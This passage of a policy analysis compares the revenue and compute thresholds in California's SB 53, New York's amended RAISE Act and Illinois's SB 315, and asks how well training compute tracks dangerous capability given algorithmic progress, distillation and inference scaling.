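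The revenue of affiliates counts too. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, whom the developer controls, or who has the same controlling owner, directly or through intermediaries. The July amendment had counted only the developer's own revenue, so a rich company could have moved its AI work into a subsidiary with no sales. The enacted definition closes that route but leaves two questions open:

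- **What is control?** Suppose a laboratory earns $40 million a year, and a cloud company with $100 billion in revenue owns 30 percent of it. If that stake does not amount to control, the laboratory's total stays at $40 million.
- **Do sales within a group count twice?** Suppose a laboratory sells $300 million of services to its parent company, which resells them to customers for $400 million and has no other income. Adding the two companies' revenues gives $700 million, which is above the threshold. Consolidated accounts, which leave out internal sales, would show $400 million, which is below it.

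The year also matters. A developer enters the lower tier when it starts training, because the compute test includes what it intends to use. The revenue test looks back to the preceding calendar year. As an invented example, take a company that had $80 million in revenue in 2026:

| Date | Event | Company's position |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | It trains a model above 10^26 | Lower tier |
| 1 February 2027 | It releases the model | Lower tier; publishes the basic report |
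| December 2027 | Its revenue for the year passes $500 million | Still lower tier |
| 1 January 2028 | 2027 becomes the preceding calendar year | Upper tier |

Customers would have used the model for eleven months before the company needed a safety framework. SB 53 has no grace period, so the framework would be due immediately in January 2028. But a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments only when it releases a new or substantially modified model. If the company left its 2027 model largely unchanged, it would never have to publish those summaries for that model.

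The delay can be longer for a company that grows quickly. AI companies often quote annualised revenue, which is one month's sales multiplied by twelve. Suppose a frontier developer's monthly sales rise evenly through 2027, from about $4 million in January to $50 million in December. Its annualised revenue passes $500 million in November, but its actual revenue for 2027 is $325 million. However much it sells in 2028, it cannot enter the upper tier until 1 January 2029, about fourteen months after its annualised revenue passed $500 million.

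The price of letting companies know their tier in advance is that the test lags most for those whose products are spreading fastest.

### The yearly review of the definitions

The July version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation from 2027. The enacted law gives the California Department of Technology a weaker role. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the department must recommend to the Legislature whether and how to change three definitions. The statute sets an aim for each:

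- "frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development;
- "frontier developer" should apply to developers who are themselves at that frontier;
- "large frontier developer" should apply to well-resourced frontier developers.

The department must also consider thresholds in federal and international rules, and align its recommendations with any federal definition as far as SB 53's purposes allow. It must take account of outside views and prefer simple tests that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. The revenue test is simple and developers can apply it before training, but outsiders may struggle to verify it because a private company need not publish its revenue.

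The upper tier is meant to reach "well-resourced" developers, and revenue is only one sign of resources, so the department could recommend counting investment or spending and still serve that aim. In its September analysis, the committee expected the department to be free to propose criteria based on what models can do as well. Dangerous models from poorly funded companies are harder to cover under that aim. Under the July text, the Attorney General had to promptly send the Legislature a proposal if such developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, but the enacted law has no equivalent requirement.

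The compute threshold will need review soon. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a law firm's briefing, reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. As with the EU's threshold, that growth is a reason to raise the threshold, while more efficient training is a reason to lower it. If it stays the same, more developers with modest sales will probably exceed it, and the revenue test will exempt more of them from the full duties.

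The California Department of Technology invited comments on all three definitions until 1 June 2026. It had published no recommendations by May. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027, but only the Legislature can change the thresholds.

### Illinois adopts the same tests

New York copied California's two tests, and Illinois followed with SB 315. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, though many of its duties begin in 2028. Crowell & Moring describe it as having the same two tiers, with thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual gross revenue.

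Illinois requires more of the upper tier. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that large frontier developers must undergo yearly independent audits, the kind of check that California's legislators had removed from SB 53. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, so a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue has time to prepare. The revenue test matters more in Illinois than in California because a frontier developer with $490 million in revenue avoids the audits.

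## Why did New York abandon its training-cost trigger?

New York gave up its training-cost threshold in a deal with Governor Kathy Hochul, who agreed to sign the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, if legislators afterward rewrote it to resemble California's law. State senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored the original bill, which the legislature passed in June 2025. That version based a developer's duties on how much it had spent on computation, regardless of its revenue.

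### The test that the legislature passed

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that both houses passed, defined a frontier model in two ways:

- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of more than $100 million;
- a model made by distilling one of those models, at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

The act defined a "large developer" as one that had trained at least one frontier model of either kind and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. Its duties applied only to large developers, so it had no lower tier. They had to publish a safety protocol, put appropriate safeguards in place and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They could not release a model that would create an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or doing $1 billion in damage.

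Law firms disagree about what the $5 million minimum applied to. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* describes it as the least a large developer had to spend on a single frontier model, while DLA Piper's *The RAISE Act* (2025) applies it to distilled models. DLA Piper is right about the law Hochul signed, and Cooley's description fits the bill Gounardes introduced in March 2025. That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), put the $5 million in the definition of a large developer and set no minimum cost for distilled models. Legislators moved the figure before they passed the bill.

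The move mattered less than the confusion suggests. Both texts already required a frontier model that was not distilled to cost more than $100 million, so a $5 million minimum could affect only distilled models. A company that only distilled models also had to spend more than $100 million in total to count as a large developer, which would have taken 17 models at $6 million each.

Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an...* that the clause was meant to keep companies such as DeepSeek under New York's rules. The $100 million total made it poorly suited to that purpose. The clause had more effect on developers that the act already covered, because their safety protocols had to include any distilled version of their best model that cost more than $5 million to train.

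### The deal with the governor

New York governors often sign a bill on condition that the legislature soon changes it through "chapter amendments". Hochul signed the RAISE Act on those terms on 19 December 2025. Her opening proposal, according to Lapowsky, replaced the whole text with SB 53's. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that legislators recovered the 72-hour deadline, a requirement for detailed safety plans, and a new office to oversee the law. They lost the cost test and the ban on releasing unsafe models.

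Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing. The amended text is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over 10^26 operations |
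| Who has the full duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million in total on compute for frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue above California's $500 million threshold |
| Smaller frontier developers | No duties | Much the same basic duties as in California, without the whistleblower rules |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million, for large frontier developers only |
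| Start | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 |

Ninety days from the first signing was about 19 March, so on paper the cost test may have been in force for a week.

Hochul never publicly explained why revenue was the better measure. In her approval message, quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), she objected that the bill placed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". That is a fair complaint about the duty to have "appropriate safeguards" but a weak one about the cost test, since the bill defined compute cost, while the amended law leaves "gross revenues" undefined.

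The better public argument was consistency between states. Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group, welcomed the alignment with California because it reduced "patchwork policy" and made expectations clearer for companies operating in several states. Consistency is a real benefit, but it would have been an equally good reason to adopt a cost test if California had chosen one.

According to City & State New York, the sponsors had wanted a compute-cost trigger because many AI developers raise millions or billions in venture capital while earning little or nothing, and because Chinese developers generally have lower revenue. Gounardes's office had also presented the $100 million figure as a protection for small firms, saying in June that the law would apply only to the largest AI companies (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*). When Hochul signed the bill, the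 sponsors' statement listed the ways New York's law went further than California's but did not mention the abandoned compute-cost trigger.

Bores blamed industry pressure, saying "AI oligarchs want to take over our safety" in Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure after NY Gov Hochul severely scales back AI safety legislation*. Lapowsky reported that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, had spent more than $300,000 in 2025 to oppose AI regulation in New York. In the week of Hochul's proposal, a political committee funded by the same firm and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began running an ad against Bores, a candidate for Congress. One of Lapowsky's sources guessed that the committee had scared Hochul. Her spokesperson replied that donations have no effect on government decisions. Andreessen Horowitz had published its case for revenue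 thresholds in 2025, so the outcome suited it, but no public evidence shows that lobbying decided this clause.

The industry's stated objections were of mixed quality. The American Innovators Network's *PROTECT NEW YORK'S TECH ECONOMY* warned that the $100 million would build up over a company's life and include all its research, so "every startup will eventually be covered". The total did have no time limit, but the act counted only the final training runs of frontier models, not research. A startup that trained a new $20 million model every year, without distilling a frontier model, would have added nothing to its total.

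The AI Alliance's *Don't let the RAISE Act drive New York's innovators, researchers, and businesses away* objected that the training-cost test ignored what models can do and exempted smaller foreign developers "solely on the basis of expenditure on compute". Both points are correct, but they apply at least as strongly to revenue. A revenue test also exempts a foreign developer that has spent $200 million on a model and sold very little.

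### From operations to dollars

A cost test measures computation multiplied by its price:

compute cost = (operations ÷ useful operations per chip-hour) × price per chip-hour

An H100, the NVIDIA chip in the European Commission's example, delivers about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second at 40 percent of its peak speed, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations needs about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour.

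NVIDIA's newer B200 has a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and twice that with less precise 8-bit numbers. The table keeps utilisation at 40 percent, and its hourly prices are assumptions.

| Chip and number format | Price per hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | $2 | $139 million | 7.2 × 10^25 |
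| B200, 16-bit | $4 | $123 million | 8.1 × 10^25 |
| B200, 16-bit | $3 | $93 million | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| B200, 8-bit | $4 | $62 million | 1.6 × 10^26 |

In the first two rows, the $100 million test adds nothing, because every model above 10^26 operations costs more than that to train. In the last two, some models above 10^26 operations cost less, so the test exempts them. For example, a developer using 8-bit arithmetic at $4 an hour could train a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and stay outside the act. For the B200 with 16-bit arithmetic, the test exempts some models only when the price is below about $3.24 an hour.

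A fixed dollar line is therefore a compute threshold that rises as computation gets cheaper. If the price of an operation fell by 30 percent a year, the $139 million run would cost $97 million after one year and $23 million after five. By then, $100 million would buy about 4.3 × 10^26 operations. A rising threshold suits a law meant only for the leading developers, and legislators don't have to raise it themselves. But in a law aimed at a fixed level of danger, it adds to the problem that more efficient training already causes. Prices can also go up. If a shortage raised the price of an H100 to $3 an hour, the same run would cost $208 million, although the model would be no more dangerous.

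The conversion also shows that the distillation clause could have done little about DeepSeek. At the H100 price, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated 9.4 × 10^24 operations would cost about $13 million. Even if the model counted as distilled from a frontier model, DeepSeek would have needed eight models of that size to become a large developer.

### What counts as cost when a company owns its chips

A company that owns its chips pays no hourly rent, and it could calculate very different costs for the same training run. If each H100 costs $30,000 and lasts four years, and power and buildings bring the total to $1.20 an hour, the 69 million chip-hours cost $83 million. If the company instead counted the full purchase price of the roughly 32,000 chips needed to finish in three months, the cost would be about $950 million.

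The act avoided this problem by defining compute cost as what the final training run would cost at the average published market price of cloud computing in the United States when training began. A developer that owned its chips and one that rented them would get the same figure for the same run, and so would a startup whose investor gave it free computing time. A Chinese developer with cheap electricity would have to use American prices too. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentary on the bill, called the definition "as clear and generous as one could hope".

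The trigger was less clear in some cases. Cloud companies publish different prices for immediate use and for long reservations, and the act did not specify which to average. Some companies train on chips that nobody rents out, which therefore have no rental price. Developers assessed the cost themselves and only had to do so reasonably, and the passed text dropped an earlier requirement to report total compute cost to the Attorney General each year. The meaning of "final training run" could also be disputed. If a developer spent $90 million on the main run and $40 million on reinforcement learning afterwards, the cost was either $90 million or $130 million, depending on whether the later stage counted as part of the run.

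The training-cost test still had two advantages over a revenue test. A developer could calculate the cost before training, so its duties would apply by the time it released the model, whereas under SB 53's revenue test they can begin many months after a release. Spending that much also suggests that a company can afford to comply. A compliance programme of $2 million a year would equal 2 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run. A startup may have spent its last funding on the run, but a company that can raise such a sum can usually budget for a safety plan too.

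Arizona legislators have also considered a bill, HB 4098, that uses New York's original criteria for operations, cost and distillation, according to *Beyond FLOPs* (Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, 2026).

### Who left the strict tier, and who entered it

The amendments moved developers in both directions. The examples below are invented, and each describes a developer active in New York.

| Developer | Act as passed | Amended act |
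|---|---|---|
| Startup or foreign company with $50 million in revenue; trained a model above 10^26 for $150 million | Full duties | Basic duties |
| Company that has spent over $100 million on distilling frontier models, none of its own above 10^26 | Full duties | None |
| Company that bought all rights to a frontier model and has trained none itself | Full duties | None |
| Company with $10 billion in revenue; trained a model above 10^26 for $80 million | None | Full duties |
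| Startup with $50 million in revenue; trained a model above 10^26 for $80 million | None | Basic duties |

The buyer in the third row is no longer covered because the amended act binds only those who train models, while the original transferred a seller's duties to anyone who acquired full rights to the model. Large companies now enter the strict tier when they start training a frontier model instead of when they finish one. Oddly, the exemption for academic research, which originally applied to any accredited university, now applies only to those in New York State. A rich private university elsewhere could in theory have the full duties if it trained a frontier model and made it available in New York.

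The amended act also lightened the full duties by dropping the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Under the original act, a startup in the first row fell in the strict tier, where it faced that ban and a fine of up to $10 million. Under the amended act, it has only the basic duties and, as in California, faces no civil penalty for neglecting them.

Few companies were near either threshold when the legislature made the change. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Bores in 2025 for The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, estimated that the original bill would cover a number of companies in the high single digits or low double digits. From 2027, companies that consider themselves large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the new office, which will publish a list of them. They must also help pay for the office. A frontier developer that puts its own revenue at $490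 million is exempt from both requirements and will not be listed.

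## How well does training compute track dangerous capability?

Under the three American laws, a revenue test can exempt a developer from the strict tier even if it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, but it can't bring in a developer whose dangerous model fell below that threshold. The laws therefore depend on how closely training compute tracks a model's capabilities. That link was real but loose in 2024, and most evidence since then suggests it has loosened further.

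### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler base their 2024 case on a chain of three correlations. More training compute tends to lower a model's loss, which is its average error in predicting data. Lower loss tends to improve performance on useful tasks. A more capable model can do more harm, either through misuse or because more people rely on it. Researchers have measured the first link closely enough to write "scaling laws", formulas that predict loss from compute. The other two are less regular. Loss can fall smoothly while a particular ability seems to appear suddenly, and harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk".

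People who prefer training compute to more accurate measures do so for practical reasons. Compute is known early, outsiders can check it, and it is hard to game. A developer might lower a model's score on one test without making the model much less capable, but training with less compute, using the same methods, produces a weaker model.

Because training compute is a crude measure of dangerous capability, they want a compute threshold to trigger mainly notification and testing. The test results would then determine which safeguards the developer needs, and a developer that took precautions early, such as guarding the model's weights, could drop them if the tests went well. The EU's rebuttal procedure roughly fits this design. California's law has no equivalent, so a model trained with more than 10^26 operations remains a frontier model regardless of its test results.

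When a threshold serves as a first filter, missing a dangerous model is a worse error than including a harmless one. Including a harmless model adds the expense of testing, but the tests can correct the mistake. Nobody has to test a model below the threshold, so a dangerous one may go undetected until something goes wrong.

### Hooker's objections

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She pointed out that no government had justified its choice of a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and concluded that the thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

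Her main evidence was the progress of small models. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, the best daily score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

Comparisons in which a small model beats a large one are weaker evidence than they look, because they are based on parameters instead of training operations. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations, as many as training a 176-billion-parameter model on about 680 billion tokens. The small model can beat the large one because its developer used the same compute to train it on more data.

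Hooker also objected that a count of operations doesn't reflect safety training. Two models with the same total get the same classification even if only one was trained to refuse dangerous requests. She also asked how to treat a product that combines several models, each below the threshold. The European Commission's guidelines have since answered this only for parameters merged into a single model. The laws still assess models one at a time, even though AI agents often work together and use outside tools.

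Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had paid too little attention to the thresholds' purpose. She was judging compute as a measure of risk, while they were defending it as a way to choose which models to examine. If thresholds only select models for examination, the objection that some safe models exceed them is much weaker, because an examination can clear those models. The objection that some capable models fall below the thresholds is not weakened in the same way, and developments since 2024 mostly relate to it.

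### Falling compute needs

Developers keep finding better model designs and training data, so each year they need less compute to reach a given ability. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, compares two OpenAI models that took about the same compute to train. The small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, does much better than GPT-3, from 2020, on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. From comparisons of this kind, Epoch AI calculates that the compute needed for a given score fell two- to fivefold a year.

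Until recently, most estimates of algorithmic progress in LLMs were close to threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three: an older Epoch AI figure equivalent to 2.8 times a year, a guess of about four times from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and about three times from *The Price of Progress* (2025). These figures agree partly by accident, since the last one measures the operations needed to run a model, not to train one.

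Epoch AI's best guess is now that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, once post-training is included, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. Other estimates are higher. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fitted a trend for each level of ability, using the models that had reached that level with the least compute so far. The weighted average of those trends was 60-fold a year.

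A model that matches today's 10^26 model slips under 10^25 once compute needs have fallen by a factor of ten. The waiting time is:

years = 1 ÷ log₁₀(yearly reduction factor)

| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Time until 10^25 operations are enough |
|---|---|
| 2 (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 3.3 years |
| 3 (older estimates) | 2.1 years |
| 10 (Epoch AI's best guess) | 1 year |
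| 50 (high end of Epoch AI's range) | 7 months |

Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 operations. If the compute needed to match it falls tenfold a year, a developer could do so with less than 10^26 operations from about October 2025 and less than 10^25 from about October 2026. If it falls threefold a year, those dates become July 2026 and August 2028. If Grok 3 was dangerous enough to warrant California's duties, a fixed threshold of 10^26 would be too high to cover every equally capable model after October 2025 at the tenfold rate, or after July 2026 at the threefold rate.

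There are good reasons to doubt the faster rate. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's essay, notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make the later model's methods about a million times as efficient. Yet the two designs are fairly similar. Better data may explain much of the difference. Some improvements also help more in larger training runs. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A developer with little compute may therefore gain less than the yearly average suggests. Developers can also tune models to do well on the tests that researchers use to measure progress.

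One company's figures are more modest. *Kimi K3* (2026), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, reports that the new model converts compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, Kimi K2. With that gain, matching the ability from a 10^26-operation training run would take 4 × 10^25 operations, which is below California's threshold but above the EU's. Competitors still catch up quickly, by various means. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January.

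### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

A language model learns to predict text in its main training run, called pre-training, and reinforcement learning comes afterwards. Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming tasks to make "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. This training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models gained as much on tests of mathematics and graduate-level science as they would have from about ten times the training compute.

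Both sides in 2024 knew that the stages after pre-training could matter, and both cited a 2023 estimate that such enhancements were equivalent to using 5 to 20 times the training compute. Hooker took this as proof that a count of training operations is the wrong measure. Heim and Koessler suggested that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower as a safety buffer. They expected the later stages to improve models gradually, without letting a model overtake others that had used far more pre-training compute.

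According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 in 2025 than for GPT-4.5 because it put more effort into post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If that is right, GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in mid-2025, was below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A model like GPT-5 could therefore fall outside SB 53's safety framework even though its developer is one of the largest.

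Training compute was also a poor guide to how the leading models ranked that year. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, more than seven times its estimate for GPT-4.5. Yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that assessors had not found Grok 4 markedly better than the smaller GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked its rivals' more efficient methods.

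California and the EU both count the compute used for reinforcement learning. But an operation used for reinforcement learning can add more capability than one used for pre-training, so a model can become more dangerous with the same total compute, and a fixed threshold can miss models it should cover. This problem may ease as developers scale up both stages. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

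### Computation spent on answers

A developer can also improve a finished model's results without adding to its training compute, by using more compute on each question. The model may write a longer chain of reasoning, or produce many answers from which it or another program picks the best.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below a training compute threshold could become as powerful as the models above it if given more computation at inference, when it is being used. It reproduces results from ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, in which performance had not levelled off after this computation increased 10,000-fold.

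The extra work can be affordable for a single question. Suppose a model with 50 billion active parameters writes a 1,000-token answer. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes 10^14 operations. Ten thousand times as much is 10^18, which an H100 at the useful speed assumed earlier would finish in about 42 minutes, for about $1.40 at $2 an hour. Chips usually run less efficiently when they generate text, so the real cost would be higher. Developers can't afford this for every question from millions of users, but somebody planning a cyberattack may need only a few very good answers.

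A model from the generation of GPT-4 (2023) would probably benefit little from most of a 100,000-fold increase, because using it well takes further research and training. The benefit is therefore greatest for recent reasoning models, including those below the thresholds.

This too makes a fixed threshold cover too few models, and lawmakers would struggle to correct it by counting the extra operations. The total would depend on how each customer uses the model, which the developer cannot know before training and, if the model is open-weight, may never find out. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests that a law might keep the 10^26-operation training threshold and add a lower one for some systems.

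### Distillation

Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, which saves compute by avoiding much of the trial and error that went into the larger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the ability of BERT, a language model from 2018, with about 3 percent of the compute.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with models trained on its outputs. The comparison uses AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which guessing would score 25 percent.

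| Model | Active parameters | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Largest student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept most of R1's ability, while the smallest scored less than half as high as R1 on both tests. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens. For the largest student, the standard formula gives 6 × 32 billion × 4 billion, or about 7.7 × 10^20 operations. That is about 1/13,000 of 10^25, not counting the compute used to train the student's base model.

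Epoch AI thinks distillation probably reduces the compute a developer needs for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but doubts the reduction reaches tenfold. The reduction can be far larger for a single subject such as mathematics. This is a problem for laws about catastrophic risk, because a model may be dangerous even if it excels at only one thing, such as finding flaws in software.

Distillation lets capable models fall below a fixed compute threshold, because the laws generally don't add the teacher's training compute to the student's total. But a student rarely surpasses its teacher in every area, so tests of the teacher give some warning of what its students might do, provided the teacher was above the threshold. Companies can also withhold their strongest models from the public so that others can't use them as teachers.

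### Biological models

Some models are trained on DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text and images, and do one scientific job, such as predicting a protein's shape. Scientists use them to develop medicines, but some could also help someone design a more dangerous virus or toxin. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that these models need about a hundredth as much training compute as general-purpose models. In 2025, Epoch AI looked for biological models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found none.

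The general thresholds therefore miss all the known ones. Lowering the thresholds would not help, because the European and American laws cover only general-purpose models. Lawmakers would need a separate rule.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, required reports on models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10^23 operations. Hooker pointed out that a protein model called xTrimoPGLM had used six times that amount, and that many others were within a factor of ten of the threshold, without any clear increase in risk. The threshold may therefore have covered too many models.

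A developer could easily avoid the lower threshold for biological models by keeping biological sequences to just under half of the training data, so that only the general threshold of 10^26 operations applied. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold suits biology, because data quality matters more there, researchers know less about how capability grows with compute, and a low threshold would cover many laboratories.

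### How many models exceed the thresholds

When Heim and Koessler wrote in July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Grok 3 passed that figure in February 2025, so accounts that still say no such model exists are out of date. Epoch AI's estimates also put Grok 4 above it, and probably Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. The actual number of models above 10^26 by late 2026 is very likely higher than these three, because leading developers now publish few details of their training.

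Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 has 33 publicly known models above 10^25 FLOP, and its researchers could not rule out another 22. They searched new releases from the large developers, test rankings and popular downloads. Where a developer had published enough, they calculated compute from parameters and tokens, or from chips and training time. Otherwise they often inferred it from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It would have put Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. The inferred figures can't be used as evidence that compute tracks ability, because the method assumes that it does.

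The forecasts that law firms and think tanks quote come from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch AI first projected the size of each year's largest training run from spending on chips, computation per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumed that the training compute of other models would be distributed below that maximum roughly as it had been since 2010, and counted how many models would exceed each threshold.

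| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment levels off | About 10 | 61 |
| Past trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
| Investment booms | About 80 | 528 |

These figures cover only "notable" models, such as those that set records or that many people use. All versions built on one training run count as a single model, so a regulator that counted each version separately would have more models to oversee. But the state laws apply to developers, and 235 models could come from far fewer companies.

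Models will accumulate above the EU's lower threshold sooner. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in August 2026, so at that size it would have roughly three to nine models per person.

Epoch AI expects 10^26 FLOP to go from the largest scale of training in 2025 to an average one among notable models by 2030. Many models trained with that much compute will then be well behind the leaders. A fixed threshold meant to single out the most advanced models will therefore catch too many, while efficient, distilled and specialised models fall below it. The Center for Data Innovation points out that both errors can occur at once.

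Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts to cover a fixed percentage of each year's models. This would keep the regulator's workload steadier, but it would also exempt models as capable as those it covered a year or two earlier, even if society were no better able to cope with them. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to plan for replacing compute as the measure, as well as for changing the threshold.

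Raising the compute threshold alone would help only briefly. Epoch AI's middle forecast is that more than 100 models will exceed 10^27 training operations by 2030. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year, a developer could match a 10^27 model a year later with 10^26 operations.

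## Which developers would a revenue test miss?

A developer can avoid California's full duties because it earns too little, its models took too little compute to train, or American authorities cannot easily enforce the law against it. The revenue test misses a developer only if that developer would face the full duties with higher revenue. As of late 2026, there is no public evidence of a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations while it and its affiliates had combined revenue below $500 million. Anthropic was probably such a company for much of 2025, and a few well-funded laboratories could be in that position now without outsiders knowing.

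### Anthropic's revenue, year by year

Anthropic's case is unusually well documented because the company had to disclose its finances before selling shares to the public. It publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. According to *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss* (Almazora, 2026), revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. The table applies California's test to each year as if the law had always existed. The compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates from mid-2025.

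| Year | Preceding year's revenue | Above $500 million? | Main models released that year, with estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Unknown, but Anthropic released its first Claude model only in 2023 | No | First Claude: unknown |
| 2024 | $41 million | No | Claude 3 Opus: 1.6 × 10^25; Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 2025 | $386 million | No | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 3.4 × 10^25; Claude Sonnet 4: 5.0 × 10^25; Claude Opus 4: 1.5 × 10^26 |
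| 2026 | $4.59 billion | Yes | Claude Opus 4.6 and its successors: unknown |

Anthropic would first have counted as large on 1 January 2026, the day SB 53 took effect. It had already released the models in the first three rows. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, matters most because it was probably the company's first model above 10^26. Epoch AI calls the compute estimate speculative and gives a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. If the central estimate is right, and if SB 53 had applied in 2025, Anthropic would have had only the lower tier's duties for the first seven months after release.

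The delay came mostly from the test's use of the preceding calendar year. Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $1 billion at the end of 2024 and $1.4 billion a few months later, as Osawa, Mascarenhas and Palazzolo reported in *Anthropic's Claude Drives Strong Revenue Growth While Powering 'Manus' Sensation*. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, puts actual sales at $1.16 billion for the first half of 2025. The second-quarter growth rate that Almazora reports implies that about $370 million of that came in the first quarter. A test based on the four most recent quarters would therefore have classified Anthropic as large at the end of March 2025, before it released Opus 4.

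A lower threshold would also have worked. Under the $100 million threshold in California's first revenue test, Anthropic's 2024 revenue would have put it in the upper tier from January 2025.

Revenue from Anthropic's investors would probably not have changed the result, because neither Amazon nor Google appears to control the company. Amazon has put at least $13 billion into Anthropic and Google has committed up to $40 billion. If either investor controlled Anthropic, that investor's sales would count and Anthropic would have been large from the start. But according to the S-1, Anthropic's strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of shares that normally carries no votes. The seven co-founders' company will have 50.1 percent of the vote on ordinary matters, and a separate trust will choose most of the board.

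Anthropic has had its own published safety policy since 2023, so the public would have lost little if the company had been exempt in 2025. An exemption would matter more for a company that grew as fast but had no such policy.

### Laboratories with funding and no sales

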